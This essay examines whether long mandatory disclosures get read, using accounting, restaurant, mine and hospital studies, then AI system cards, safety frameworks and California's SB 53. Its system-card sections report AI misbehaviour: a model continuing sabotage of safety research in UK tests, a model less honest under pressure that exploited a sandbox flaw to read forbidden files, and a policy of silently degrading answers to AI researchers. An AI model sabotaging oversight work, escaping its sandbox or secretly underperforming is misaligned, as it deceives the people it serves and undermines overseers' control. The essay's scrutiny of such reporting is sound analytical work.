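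Other researchers compared judgments with real outcomes. In 1980 Cornelius Casey asked loan officers to predict which companies would go bankrupt. Hartmann and Weißenberger report that the loan officers did somewhat better with a balance sheet and income statement than with financial ratios alone, but that adding the notes to the accounts brought no further improvement. *The effect of information selection, information processing and task complexity* (Simnett, 1996) describes an experiment with 100 auditors that separated choosing information from combining it. The auditors were less accurate because they had difficulty choosing the right information, and those with the heaviest load also had trouble combining it. Experience helped them choose information but not combine it.

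*The effect of stage of development and financial health* (1999) found that the auditors who best judged whether a company would survive looked at fewer pieces of information. That may only mean that good auditors know which information to look at, so giving the others less would not necessarily improve their judgment.

Hartmann and Weißenberger reviewed 57 papers on overload in accounting. The table counts the results on accuracy that they list. Some studies appear in more than one row.

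| What readers received more of | Accuracy rose | Rose, then fell | Fell | No significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts of unspecified type | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Relevant facts | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Facts that repeat other facts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Irrelevant facts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The same data in finer detail | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Only three of the 22 results show the full inverted U. A study that compares just two amounts of information cannot detect this pattern, which partly explains the low number. But in one of the three, participants could not reach the best answer until they received extra facts, so the task's design produced the initial rise in accuracy. The most common result is no significant effect. Hartmann and Weißenberger conclude that accuracy tends to fall once information passes a certain level, but they do not rate the evidence as clear. They found firmer evidence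 that people given more to read take longer and use a smaller share of it.

The evidence on confidence is also mixed. Collins's *Additional information* describes a study of professional handicappers, who predict horse races. With five facts about each race, they picked 17% of the winners and expected to pick 19%. With forty, they still picked 17% but expected to pick more than 30%. This is the overconfidence that Paredes warned about. But in the accounting review, none of the seven results on confidence shows it rising with more information, and one shows it falling. The handicappers received their facts in stages and revised their predictions each time, which may have made them feel their predictions were improving.

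Two studies of financial analysts come closest to the problem of mandatory disclosure, because they use real company filings. Impink and colleagues (2021) used key words to estimate how much regulation had added to companies' filings. As this amount grew, analysts' earnings forecasts first became more accurate, then less accurate. Past a certain point, forecasts also came later and varied more between analysts. Zhang found in *Information Overload* that analysts' forecasts were less accurate when companies filed more documents with the SEC, especially for small companies and those with uncertain prospects. Neither study could assign filings at random, so the companies that file most may simply be harder to predict. Zhang controlled for fixed differences between companies and for changes in their activities, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation.

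### Documents that nobody opens

Participants in an experiment are shown the information, but outside the laboratory people can ignore it, and most do. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen, in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those who did read no more than a small part of it.

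This supports Ben-Shahar and Schneider's doubt that a few careful readers protect everyone else. At that rate, a company with 10,000 shoppers would lose at most 20 of them if every reader rejected its bad terms. Shoppers could open the licences in a click or two, so access was not the obstacle. A shorter licence might attract more readers, but many shoppers probably never saw how long the licence was.

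More is at stake in companies' annual reports, and their audience is more professional. Every American public company files one, called a 10-K, with the SEC, which posts it on a public website called EDGAR. Using the site's records from 2003 to 2012, Loughran and McDonald (2017) found in *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* that investors requested the average company's report only 28.4 times in total on the day of filing and the day after. A few popular companies raise that average. The median company had nine requests on the day it filed, according to a passage quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *Who Reads Financial Reports* (2018).

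Loughran and McDonald infer that investors generally do not do fundamental research on stocks. That goes a little too far, because many professionals get the same reports through services such as Bloomberg, which EDGAR's records do not cover. *The Determinants and Consequences of Information Acquisition via EDGAR* (Drake, Roulstone and Thornock, 2015) found that the average user visited the site very few times a quarter, while a small group used it almost daily and opened many filings. Nine readers may still be enough to move a share price, but a software licence has no similar mechanism through which a few readers can have an effect.

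### How annual reports doubled in length

*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) analysed 75,991 annual reports from 10,452 companies. The median report grew from 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. It also became harder to read and more repetitive, and copied more from the previous year's report. It contained more boilerplate (standard wording that could apply to almost any company) and fewer specific names, places, dates and numbers.

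To trace the extra words, the researchers used software that sorts text into topics according to which words tend to appear together. Three of the 150 topics it identified accounted for virtually all of the growth: the value of assets, companies' internal financial controls, and the risks companies face. Each grew sharply when a new rule on the subject took effect. Changes in companies' size, complexity and exposure to lawsuits explained little of the growth.

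Companies also wrote more on these topics when the rules were less relevant to them, and that text was especially generic. They tailored the section on asset values better and seem to have left out more immaterial information there. A rule that lets companies omit immaterial items may therefore reduce padding, but it also gives them more room to omit something important.

None of this shows that the longer reports misled anyone. Dyer and colleagues say their measures do not capture how useful the text is, particularly to sophisticated readers. A repeated warning, for example, could help someone who reads only one section. In a published discussion of the Dyer paper, Miller (2017) warned against drawing strong conclusions from any one of its findings.

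### The warnings investors missed

Because companies reuse so much text, a change in wording can be informative. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) measured how much the annual and quarterly reports of American companies changed from one year to the next, using all those filed from 1995 to 2014. It calculated what an investor would have earned by buying shares in companies whose reports changed little and betting against those whose reports changed a lot. After allowing for the usual risks, the strategy earned 0.34% to 0.58% a month over the following year, or up to 7% a year. When based only on changes to the section on risks, it earned more than 22% a year.

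About 86% of the changes to the reports were negative in tone, and large changes predicted bankruptcies and lower profits. Yet share prices did not react when companies filed the reports. They moved months later, when the bad news reached investors some other way.

Baxter, a medical products company, filed a report in February 2010 that mentioned the Food and Drug Administration 71% more often than the year before. In 2009 it had warned of possible "additional charges" related to its Colleague infusion pump, and now it warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price did not move. In late April the *New York Times* reported that regulators were getting stricter about such pumps, and ten days later it reported that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares lost more than 20% in the two weeks around the articles.

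*Lazy Prices* supports both sides of the argument about disclosure. The required reports contained valuable information that investors did not have from other sources, as supporters of mandatory disclosure would hope. But investors failed to notice it, even with a great deal of money at stake. They routinely compare this year's sales with last year's because companies print the two figures side by side, but nobody prints the two years' wording that way.

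It is less clear that length was to blame. Earlier researchers had found that prices once responded immediately to large changes in the text, but that this response faded over time. Cohen and colleagues suggest that reports may have become too long and complex for investors to keep up. But changes in wording predicted returns even after they controlled for the length of each report, so investors also missed changes in shorter reports. This looks more like inattention than overload in the strict sense. As far as anyone can tell from the price, Baxter's investors overlooked the new warning rather than weighing it badly.

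### Bulk by accident and by design

A company that wants to hide bad news can put it in a long document where readers may miss it. In 2008 Feng Li found that American companies with lower earnings tended to file longer reports that were harder to read. Some of these companies may have been trying to hide the reasons for their low earnings, but a bad year can also require more explanation than a good one.

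Much of the bulk has more ordinary causes. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, investors demanded more openness from other companies with complicated accounts. Paredes writes that General Electric responded in 2002 by promising figures for 26 parts of its business, up from 12. Its chief executive said that if the annual report had to be the size of the New York phone book, "that's life". Lawsuits also encourage companies to add warnings. Cohen and colleagues note that shareholders mostly sue over bad news that a company left out. Listing another risk is an easy way to guard against such lawsuits, even if it makes the serious risks harder to pick out.

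The right remedy depends on why a company adds text. A company that adds it because the rules or the courts reward it will probably write less if the rules change. A company that wants to hide something could use a strict length limit to justify leaving it out.

### Who gets overloaded, and when

Extra information can make people judge worse, but the evidence for this is weaker than drawings of the curve suggest. The effect is most likely when someone has to combine many facts into one judgement and has little time. It can affect specialists as well as the public. Specialists are better at finding the facts that matter, but in Simnett's study, more experienced auditors were no better at combining them. Working together seems to help. In a 1995 experiment described by Hartmann and Weißenberger, Stocks and Harrell found that groups used more facts as they received more, while individuals did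 not.

Members of the public are more likely to never open a document than to be confused by it. Shortening it will do little for them unless it also reaches them when they have a decision to make.

Asking readers whether they feel overloaded is a poor way to find out whether they are. The detergent shoppers were happier with more information, and Chewning and Harrell's participants did not notice that they had started to use less of it. A regulator that wants to know whether a document helps readers judge well has to check what they conclude from it.

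The range of five to ten attributes refers to facts that someone weighs against each other in a single choice, so these studies do not suggest a page limit. Finding one test result in a 200-page system card is easier than judging from a one-page table of twelve scores whether a model is safe. Length does more harm when most of the text stays the same from one edition to the next, because readers learn to skip it and then miss what has changed.

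## Can anyone use the documents AI developers publish?

The experiments on information overload used detergents, houses and company accounts, and none tested system cards. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues thought a page or two was enough to document a model. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, has 244 pages, according to Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026). Reading it at three minutes a page would take about twelve hours.

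| Document | Date | Pages | Reading time at three minutes a page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card as first proposed | 2019 | 1–2 | 3–6 minutes |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | about 60 | 3 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | 244 | 12 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 317 | 16 hours |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | 212 | 11 hours |

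Three minutes a page is a rough guess. Some pages contain little more than a captioned chart, while those on the biology tests would take most people much longer. At that rate, the three Claude cards, which total 773 pages, would take about 39 hours to read. That is a full working week for three documents from one developer, and Anthropic released other models in the same five months.

Legal requirements account for little of the length of these documents. OpenAI published its sixty pages on GPT-4 when no law required it to publish any. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, and its second chapter runs to at least page 34.

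The June 2026 card also goes well beyond the summary of catastrophic risk assessments that SB 53 requires. It has 42 pages on the risks in Anthropic's safety framework and 12 on cybersecurity. Another 119 cover alignment, or whether the model behaves as its developer intends, and part of that chapter is about loss of control, which SB 53 also covers. But 90 pages are about the model's welfare and its general abilities, such as coding and financial analysis, and SB 53 requires neither. Companies' annual reports grew mainly when new rules took effect, so a regulator could shorten them by changing the rules, but repealing SB 53 would probably do little to shorten a system card.

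Cards do not always get longer. The September card is a third shorter than the one from June, mostly because Anthropic cut the alignment chapter from 119 pages to 49.

### Short cards and simple numbers

In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested whether shorter impact assessments work better. These are reports on the risks and benefits of a particular use of AI. The researchers first asked twelve people in three focus groups what such a report should contain, and designed a card from the answers. The card gives the system's name, purpose and risk level under the EU's AI Act, followed by the benefits, the risks, what the company does about the risks and how to report a problem.

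They then recruited 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public chosen to match the American population by age, sex and race. Each person received either the card or the full report on a proposed AI system and wrote an email supporting or opposing it, much as a compliance officer might advise an ethics committee. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. All three also preferred the card, the public most of all.

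The card was shorter than the report, but it also used plainer language and a layout designed for easy reading, so the experiment does not show how much brevity contributed. A well-written email can also recommend the wrong thing. Bogucka and colleagues mention an earlier study in which non-experts found a short AI model card easier to understand than a long one, but rated the AI as slightly less trustworthy after reading it. If that result is typical, developers have a commercial reason to prefer the long version.

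*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) studied how people choose among AI systems when they know more or less about them. In one task, participants read a hotel review and judged whether it was deceptive. They could answer themselves or let one of ten AI systems decide, some of which were bad, and they had ten rounds in which to learn. Each system had a score for accuracy and a score for data quality, which stood for how well it would cope with new cases. Some participants saw neither score, some saw only accuracy and some saw both. The researchers also varied how many of the ten systems were bad, but they showed both scores only when bad systems were common.

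Participants who saw neither number used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common. Those who saw the accuracy delegated about as often but chose better systems. This improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, although it shrank when bad systems made up most of the market. Participants who saw both numbers avoided the bad systems, but they delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. As a result, they did about 20% worse than if they had delegated everything.

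Erlei and colleagues suggest that light, enforceable disclosure rules may work better than detailed reporting. Their results support light rules more than they support the comparison with detailed reporting. Two numbers are hardly an overload, and the second seems to have helped people avoid bad systems. Even with this information, people were reluctant to use the good systems, perhaps because they disliked the risk, and they lost out as a result.

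Both experiments are better evidence about customers than about experts who scrutinise frontier models. The participants had a narrow decision to make and were given only the relevant facts. In the hotel-review experiment, the researchers knew which systems were bad and showed participants accurate numbers, but an expert reading a system card has no guarantee that its numbers are accurate. She may want to check, for example, Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5 falls short of the company's threshold for helping to make novel biological weapons, which Anthropic called much less clear than its judgements for earlier models. To do that, she needs the methods, results and caveats that a short card would leave out.

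### Bad results on page 130

A long document also lets a developer put bad news where few people will see it. Reviewers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's June card with four of its earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They concluded that Anthropic had reported declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Their main example came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Mythos 5 before release and, by their account, found it about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research.

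The result is on page 130 of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it is narrower than Simula's article suggests. The UK testers used the model as a research assistant to see whether it would sabotage AI safety work. It never did so when it started a task from scratch. The testers then gave it a transcript in which it appeared to have already begun the sabotage, and let it carry on. Mythos 5 continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for two other recent Claude models. The testers called the increase "noteworthy", but they were unsure what it meant for ordinary use, where a model may never be in that position.

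Anthropic left this result out of the executive summary, where it described the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than that of Mythos Preview. The summary did mention another decline that Simula lists, in how the model responds to people who talk about suicide and self-harm, so Simula's criticism is partly right. But Simula's article doesn't mention that the sabotage was already under way, which makes the model look worse than it did in the test. Few people will read 317 pages, so somebody has to condense them, and here both Anthropic's summary and Simula's article left out something important.

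A summary can also contain a mistake. Anthropic's executive summary listed the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low", while the chapter it summarised listed it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June, after sixteen days. The company treats the difference as meaningful. In September it raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because the summer's break-ins had made it less certain.

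The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more forthcoming about bad results. Anthropic reports there that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and may be harder to monitor. It also reports that the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox during outside testing to read files it was not supposed to reach. But the shorter alignment chapter no longer has a separate section for the UK institute's tests, where the result about sabotage appeared in June.

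Even a reader with unlimited time would have to take some published results on trust. Simula found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on internal testing software or proprietary methods, and others on very large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. The reviewers found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and thought Anthropic gave more information than either about comparisons with rivals and about test questions that had leaked into its training data.

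### Changes that developers do not point out

Investors in the Baxter case missed a change in wording because nobody printed the old and new versions side by side. Developers also revise their safety frameworks, and most publish some account of what they changed, such as a changelog or a blog post. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much these accounts leave out.

Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. For twelve revisions, Zhu compared the old and new texts commitment by commitment, which produced 710 entries. Zhu counts a change as material if it alters what the commitment covers, when it applies, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the company will disclose or what happens after a bad result.

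Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn of each change. A change is announced if this reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account mentions the subject without explaining what happened to it, and silent if the account does not mention even the subject. This gives two rates:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

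lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Suppose a company makes ten material changes. Its blog post explains four, covers three with the phrase "updated evaluation procedures" and omits the other three. The strict rate, which includes the vaguely covered changes, is then 6/10, or 60%. The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 3/10, or 30%.

Real revisions contain all three kinds of change. Meta openly stated in its changelog that a "high" risk rating would now lead to "Deploy with mitigations" instead of "Do not release". Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It changed this to at least every twelve months and described the change in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence". OpenAI replaced a promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing with a clause that leaves outside testing to its own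 discretion. It did not mention this change in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of what changed. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, and readers of the accounts could not have identified 64% of them on the strict reading, or 30% on the lenient reading. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account for them.

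Longer accounts were not much better. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words explaining its move from version 2.2 of its framework to version 3.0. That explanation clearly identified 28 of the 86 material changes, mentioned another 31 vaguely and omitted 27. Developers that listed more separate items tended to leave out less, though eight revisions are too few to be sure.

Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. On the strict reading, developers failed to identify 70% of these weakenings, compared with 52% of the changes that made a commitment stronger. The gap is much smaller on the lenient reading, which counts only changes left out completely, at 33% against 30%. Most of the difference comes from vague descriptions, as developers mentioned 37% of the weakenings without saying what had happened, compared with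 22% of the strengthenings. This could reflect an attempt to bury bad news, but Zhu does not infer a motive, since the people who write a changelog may simply be keener to describe new measures than old ones they loosened.

These percentages are uncertain. Zhu, working alone, wrote the coding rules and made the final decisions. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and did all the independent checks, so no other person has coded the changes. After Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Counting a whole section of a framework as one item lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Nobody has applied the measure to other kinds of company policy, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusual.

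SB 53 does not seem to have helped so far. It requires a developer to justify a material change, but not to list what changed. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions made before the law took effect and 67% for the five made after, but eight revisions are too few to show a trend.

If the old version of a framework is still available, anyone can compare it with the new one and find every change, including any the developer's account leaves out. But Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with altered text under the same name or at the same web address, and two of these had material changes. Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of a related document, its compliance framework, so outsiders cannot check the changelog for those versions.

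### What outsiders have found

Readers sometimes find something important in a very long card quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that within hours, AI researchers, developers and policy experts were objecting to one paragraph in the model's 319-page card. Anthropic had written that Fable would give weaker answers, without telling the user, when it detected requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. In a Hacker News thread titled *System Card*, a reader quoted the paragraph 52 minutes after someone posted the link.

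Anthropic backed down within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company telling *Wired*, "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize". The company kept the restriction but made it visible to users, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. Anthropic also recorded in the card's changelog that such requests would now go to an older Claude model.

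This is a strong example for supporters of disclosure, because a company published something unwelcome, outsiders noticed and the company changed its product. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The paragraph was in section 1.5, which starts on page 13 of the revised card, although Fortune described it as buried. Many of the people who read a system card on the day it comes out also build AI systems, so the paragraph was about them. A result on page 130 that mostly affects other people is less likely to have such motivated readers.

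Some findings depend on knowing several documents well. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through much of the system card for Mythos Preview section by section. Anthropic had decided not to release the model to the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software, yet had concluded under its own safety framework that catastrophic risks remained low. Mowshowitz called it alarming that the framework had failed to flag the danger that prevented the model's release. He noted that cyberattacks were not one of the framework's major categories, an omission he had criticised when Anthropic adopted it.

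Mowshowitz also reproduced an argument, based largely on the card, about Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model to date. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that Anthropic had trained away the visible signs of unwanted behaviour without understanding the cause. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who had drafted some of the wording, replied that the card was fairly open about how inadequate current methods would be for much more advanced systems. Thomas had wanted blunter language, though, and asked critics to point out other passages that seemed misleading.

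Outsiders can also notice what a developer has left out, as Parv Mahajan and his colleague did when they found no safety results for GPT-5.4 Pro. But these examples are all successes, and nobody can list the passages that every reader missed.

### AI systems as readers

Length would matter much less if AI systems could read the documents for people. A current model can process 300 pages in minutes, and researchers have started using models this way. In 2025 the Transparency Index used AI agents to help find what companies had published.

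Zhu's study gives some idea of how reliable such readers are. Zhu had one Claude model repeat the coding three times from scratch and compared the results on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The runs scored between 0.92 and 0.94 on whether a commitment had materially changed. They scored between 0.76 and 0.80 on whether the developer had announced a change, in the cases where there was a real choice to make. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries. They agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material but much less about which ones the developer had announced, with scores of about 0.6.

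So models already seem good at the kind of comparison Baxter's investors did not make. They are less dependable at deciding whether a vague sentence amounts to an admission, which people would probably disagree about too.

Zhu's models also all worked from a codebook that defined a material change, and the three repeat runs started with a list of the commitments to trace. Someone who asks a model to summarise a system card usually provides neither. Working out what matters in a long document is harder without such guidance, and Zhu did not test how well models do it unguided.

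Using AI to read these cards also creates a conflict of interest, because the companies that write the longest cards make some of the best AI readers. Someone who asks Claude to assess Anthropic's card is trusting Anthropic for both the card and the assessment. All of Zhu's AI coders were Claude models, and they judged Anthropic's revisions as well as other developers'. Using models from several companies would reduce this problem, but it would cost more, and the models may miss the same things.

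Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by giving old system cards to models trained before the public reaction and seeing which passages the models flag without hints. The paragraph about Fable 5's hidden restriction would be easy to catch, and the sabotage result on page 130 would be harder.

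## Does required disclosure change what developers do?

A disclosure rule might work even if few people read the documents. A company that must publish a test result may fix a fault before running the test, in case a journalist or regulator looks. Economists have searched for this effect in restaurants, mines and hospitals, where they could compare places with a disclosure rule to places without one.

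### Grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show viewers dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants post a grade in the window after each hygiene inspection. Inspectors had been visiting restaurants for years, but the grades let diners see the results. An A required a score of at least 90 out of 100, a B 80 to 89, and a C 70 to 79. Restaurants that scored below 70 had to post the score itself.

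Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied inspection scores and sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. The average score rose from about 75 to about 90, but roughly ten of those fifteen points came from two changes in the scoring rules. Jin and Leslie estimated that requiring restaurants to post their grades raised scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%. In cities in the county that had not yet adopted this rule, restaurants received a grade but could choose whether to post it, and their scores rose by 3.9%. This might mean that companies will disclose voluntarily once they have a standard format, or just that restaurant owners expected the rule to reach their city soon.

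Owners also had a financial reason to improve hygiene. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Afterwards, compulsory grades raised revenue by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and lowered it by 1% at those with a C. An average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A added nearly $15,000 a year.

But scores could also have risen because inspectors became more lenient once a bad grade could cost an owner thousands of dollars. To rule this out, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions and found that those for food-related illness fell by about 20% in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators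 cited the fall in illness in 61% of the policy debates it identified.

Ho and colleagues initially believed the finding and were designing a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. When they collected more years of data, they learned that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before grading began. The outbreak came mainly from a single egg ranch. Cases were already falling when restaurants began receiving grades, and they fell just as much in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

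| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then applied Jin and Leslie's method to the other southern counties, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found the same "effect". The method also relied on the false assumption that food-related illnesses and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues dropped this assumption and compared Los Angeles with the rest of the south, the apparent fall of about a quarter disappeared.

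In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that illness fell in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California. They accept that the fall is not statistically significant when Los Angeles is compared with the rest of southern California, and suggest that the grades may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. But salmonella fell by 41% in Orange County in 1998, twice as much as in Los Angeles, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Ho and colleagues also tested for effects on neighbouring areas and found none.

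They did not re-examine the scores or the revenue, so diners and owners probably responded to the grades. But without the evidence that illness fell, it is much harder to tell whether the kitchens became safer. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group that is generally favourable to the grades, mentions some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time.

### What has to happen after publication

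*Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, uses an "action cycle" to explain why some disclosure rules change behaviour and others don't. People first have to use the information in a decision they are making anyway, such as where to eat. The crime reports that students threw away failed at this step. The company then has to notice how people responded and take that into account in its own decisions, which doesn't happen if a restaurant owner loses customers over a bad grade but blames the weather.

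Ho and colleagues point out that the authors relied only on Los Angeles, their model case, for evidence about restaurant grades. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a later study in San Francisco, independently supports the idea. The researchers worked with the city and the review site Yelp, which began to show restaurants' hygiene scores. Customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to other restaurants. It fell by another 9% when Yelp added a prominent alert for the worst restaurants. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get a second one. The city had already been scoring these restaurants, so the response came from showing people the scores while they were choosing.

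### Mine safety records that were already public

The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010, requires mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. These records were already public, so any effect of the rule must come from showing them to a different audience.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with other mines. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, summarises their results for 151 registered owners. At these owners' mines, safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. Their mines also became less productive, which suggests the companies were spending time and money on safety.

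Investors seem to have been the audience that mattered for these disclosures. According to an early draft, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, a company that disclosed that inspectors had found an imminent danger at one of its mines lost 0.39% of its value on average, or about $20 million for a company worth $5 billion. Christensen and colleagues think safety probably improved because awareness of it increased.

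This is better evidence of a real gain in safety than the restaurant scores, because injuries fell as well as citations. It is still not conclusive, because mines report their own injuries, and companies registered with the SEC differ from other mine owners, so something else may have affected them at the same time.

The study also weakens the objection that SB 53 mostly requires what the big developers already publish. Repeating public information can change a company's behaviour if it reaches someone with influence over the company. But the mine owners were reporting violations that government inspectors had recorded under the same rules at every mine. AI developers choose their own tests and write up their own results, so outsiders have much less to compare.

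### Surgeons and the sickest patients

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began to publish report cards showing how many of each hospital's or surgeon's coronary bypass patients died. The report cards were meant to help patients choose and to encourage better care, but *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) points out that they also give doctors a reason to turn away the patients most likely to die.

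An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients, of whom 90 have a 2% risk of dying in surgery and ten very sick ones have a 20% risk. If the surgeon operates on everyone, about 3.8% die. If the surgeon turns away the ten sickest, the published death rate falls to 2%. But if those ten then get a weaker treatment and 30% of them die, total deaths among the 100 patients rise from 3.8 to 4.8. Report cards can adjust for how sick the patients were, but only for the signs of illness that someone recorded, and doctors often know more than that.

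Using national data on patients in Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older Americans, Dranove and colleagues found that hospitals in the two states gave severely ill patients fewer bypasses and used less effective therapies that the report cards did not cover. The report cards also had benefits, as more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better at difficult cases. On balance, though, costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. They conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

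Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues found in *Do Bad Report Cards Have Consequences?* that poorly rated and unrated surgeons in Pennsylvania lost patients, while highly rated surgeons did not gain any. So people used the information and surgeons noticed, as the action cycle requires, but some providers improved the published number at the expense of their patients. Phillip Leslie, who co-wrote the restaurant study, warned in an article by Stanford GSB (2005) that health insurers might likewise change their behaviour to get the best grade, even if the grade measured the wrong things.

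AI developers have more room than surgeons to make their reported results look better. They can usually choose their own tests, replace one that gives awkward results, or train a model on problems that resemble the test, whereas a surgeon cannot choose which deaths count. Nate Soares was partly making this point when he objected that Anthropic had trained away the visible signs of bad behaviour in Mythos Preview.

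Short, simple disclosures are easier to game. A diner can easily use a single grade, but the restaurant then has only one target to meet. A long system card with dozens of results is harder to game, but it is also harder to read.

### What developers published under SB 53

Most large American developers already had safety frameworks and system cards before SB 53, so few public documents exist only because of the law. One is Anthropic's compliance framework, which it wrote in addition to its older voluntary framework. Most of the new information has gone to the state confidentially.

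Nobody seems to have systematically compared what each developer disclosed before and after the law, and there is little sign of a big change. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro two months after the law took effect without publishing separate safety results for it. Zhu's study of safety frameworks found that developers were no better than before at pointing out their changes.

OpenAI has changed its position on California's SB 53. It was among the companies that raised concerns about the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). By June 2026 it was urging Congress, in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, to build on that law and its successors. This suggests that OpenAI can accept the requirements, but it doesn't show that the company tests its models differently.

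### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The law's first public test came within six weeks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's newly released programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release, which would have broken the law if the framework did require them.

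OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the system card had clarified it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company judged from indirect tests and expert opinion that the model lacked this ability, but said it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already ranked first in the world on tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

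The Midas Project could make this complaint only because OpenAI had published both its framework and its system card. Disclosure worked in the sense that it let an outsider compare what the company had promised with what it said it did, and find a possible gap. But the dispute depended on the wording of a document that OpenAI had written and could rewrite. A developer could most easily avoid another such complaint by making its framework clearer or less demanding, neither of which would make a model safer. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

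The California attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. It does not seem to have announced any action since, on this complaint or on the group's second complaint in September about missing risk assessments for OpenAI's Astra models. An investigation could be under way in private, but no developer is publicly known to have paid a fine under SB 53.

### How observers judge the first year

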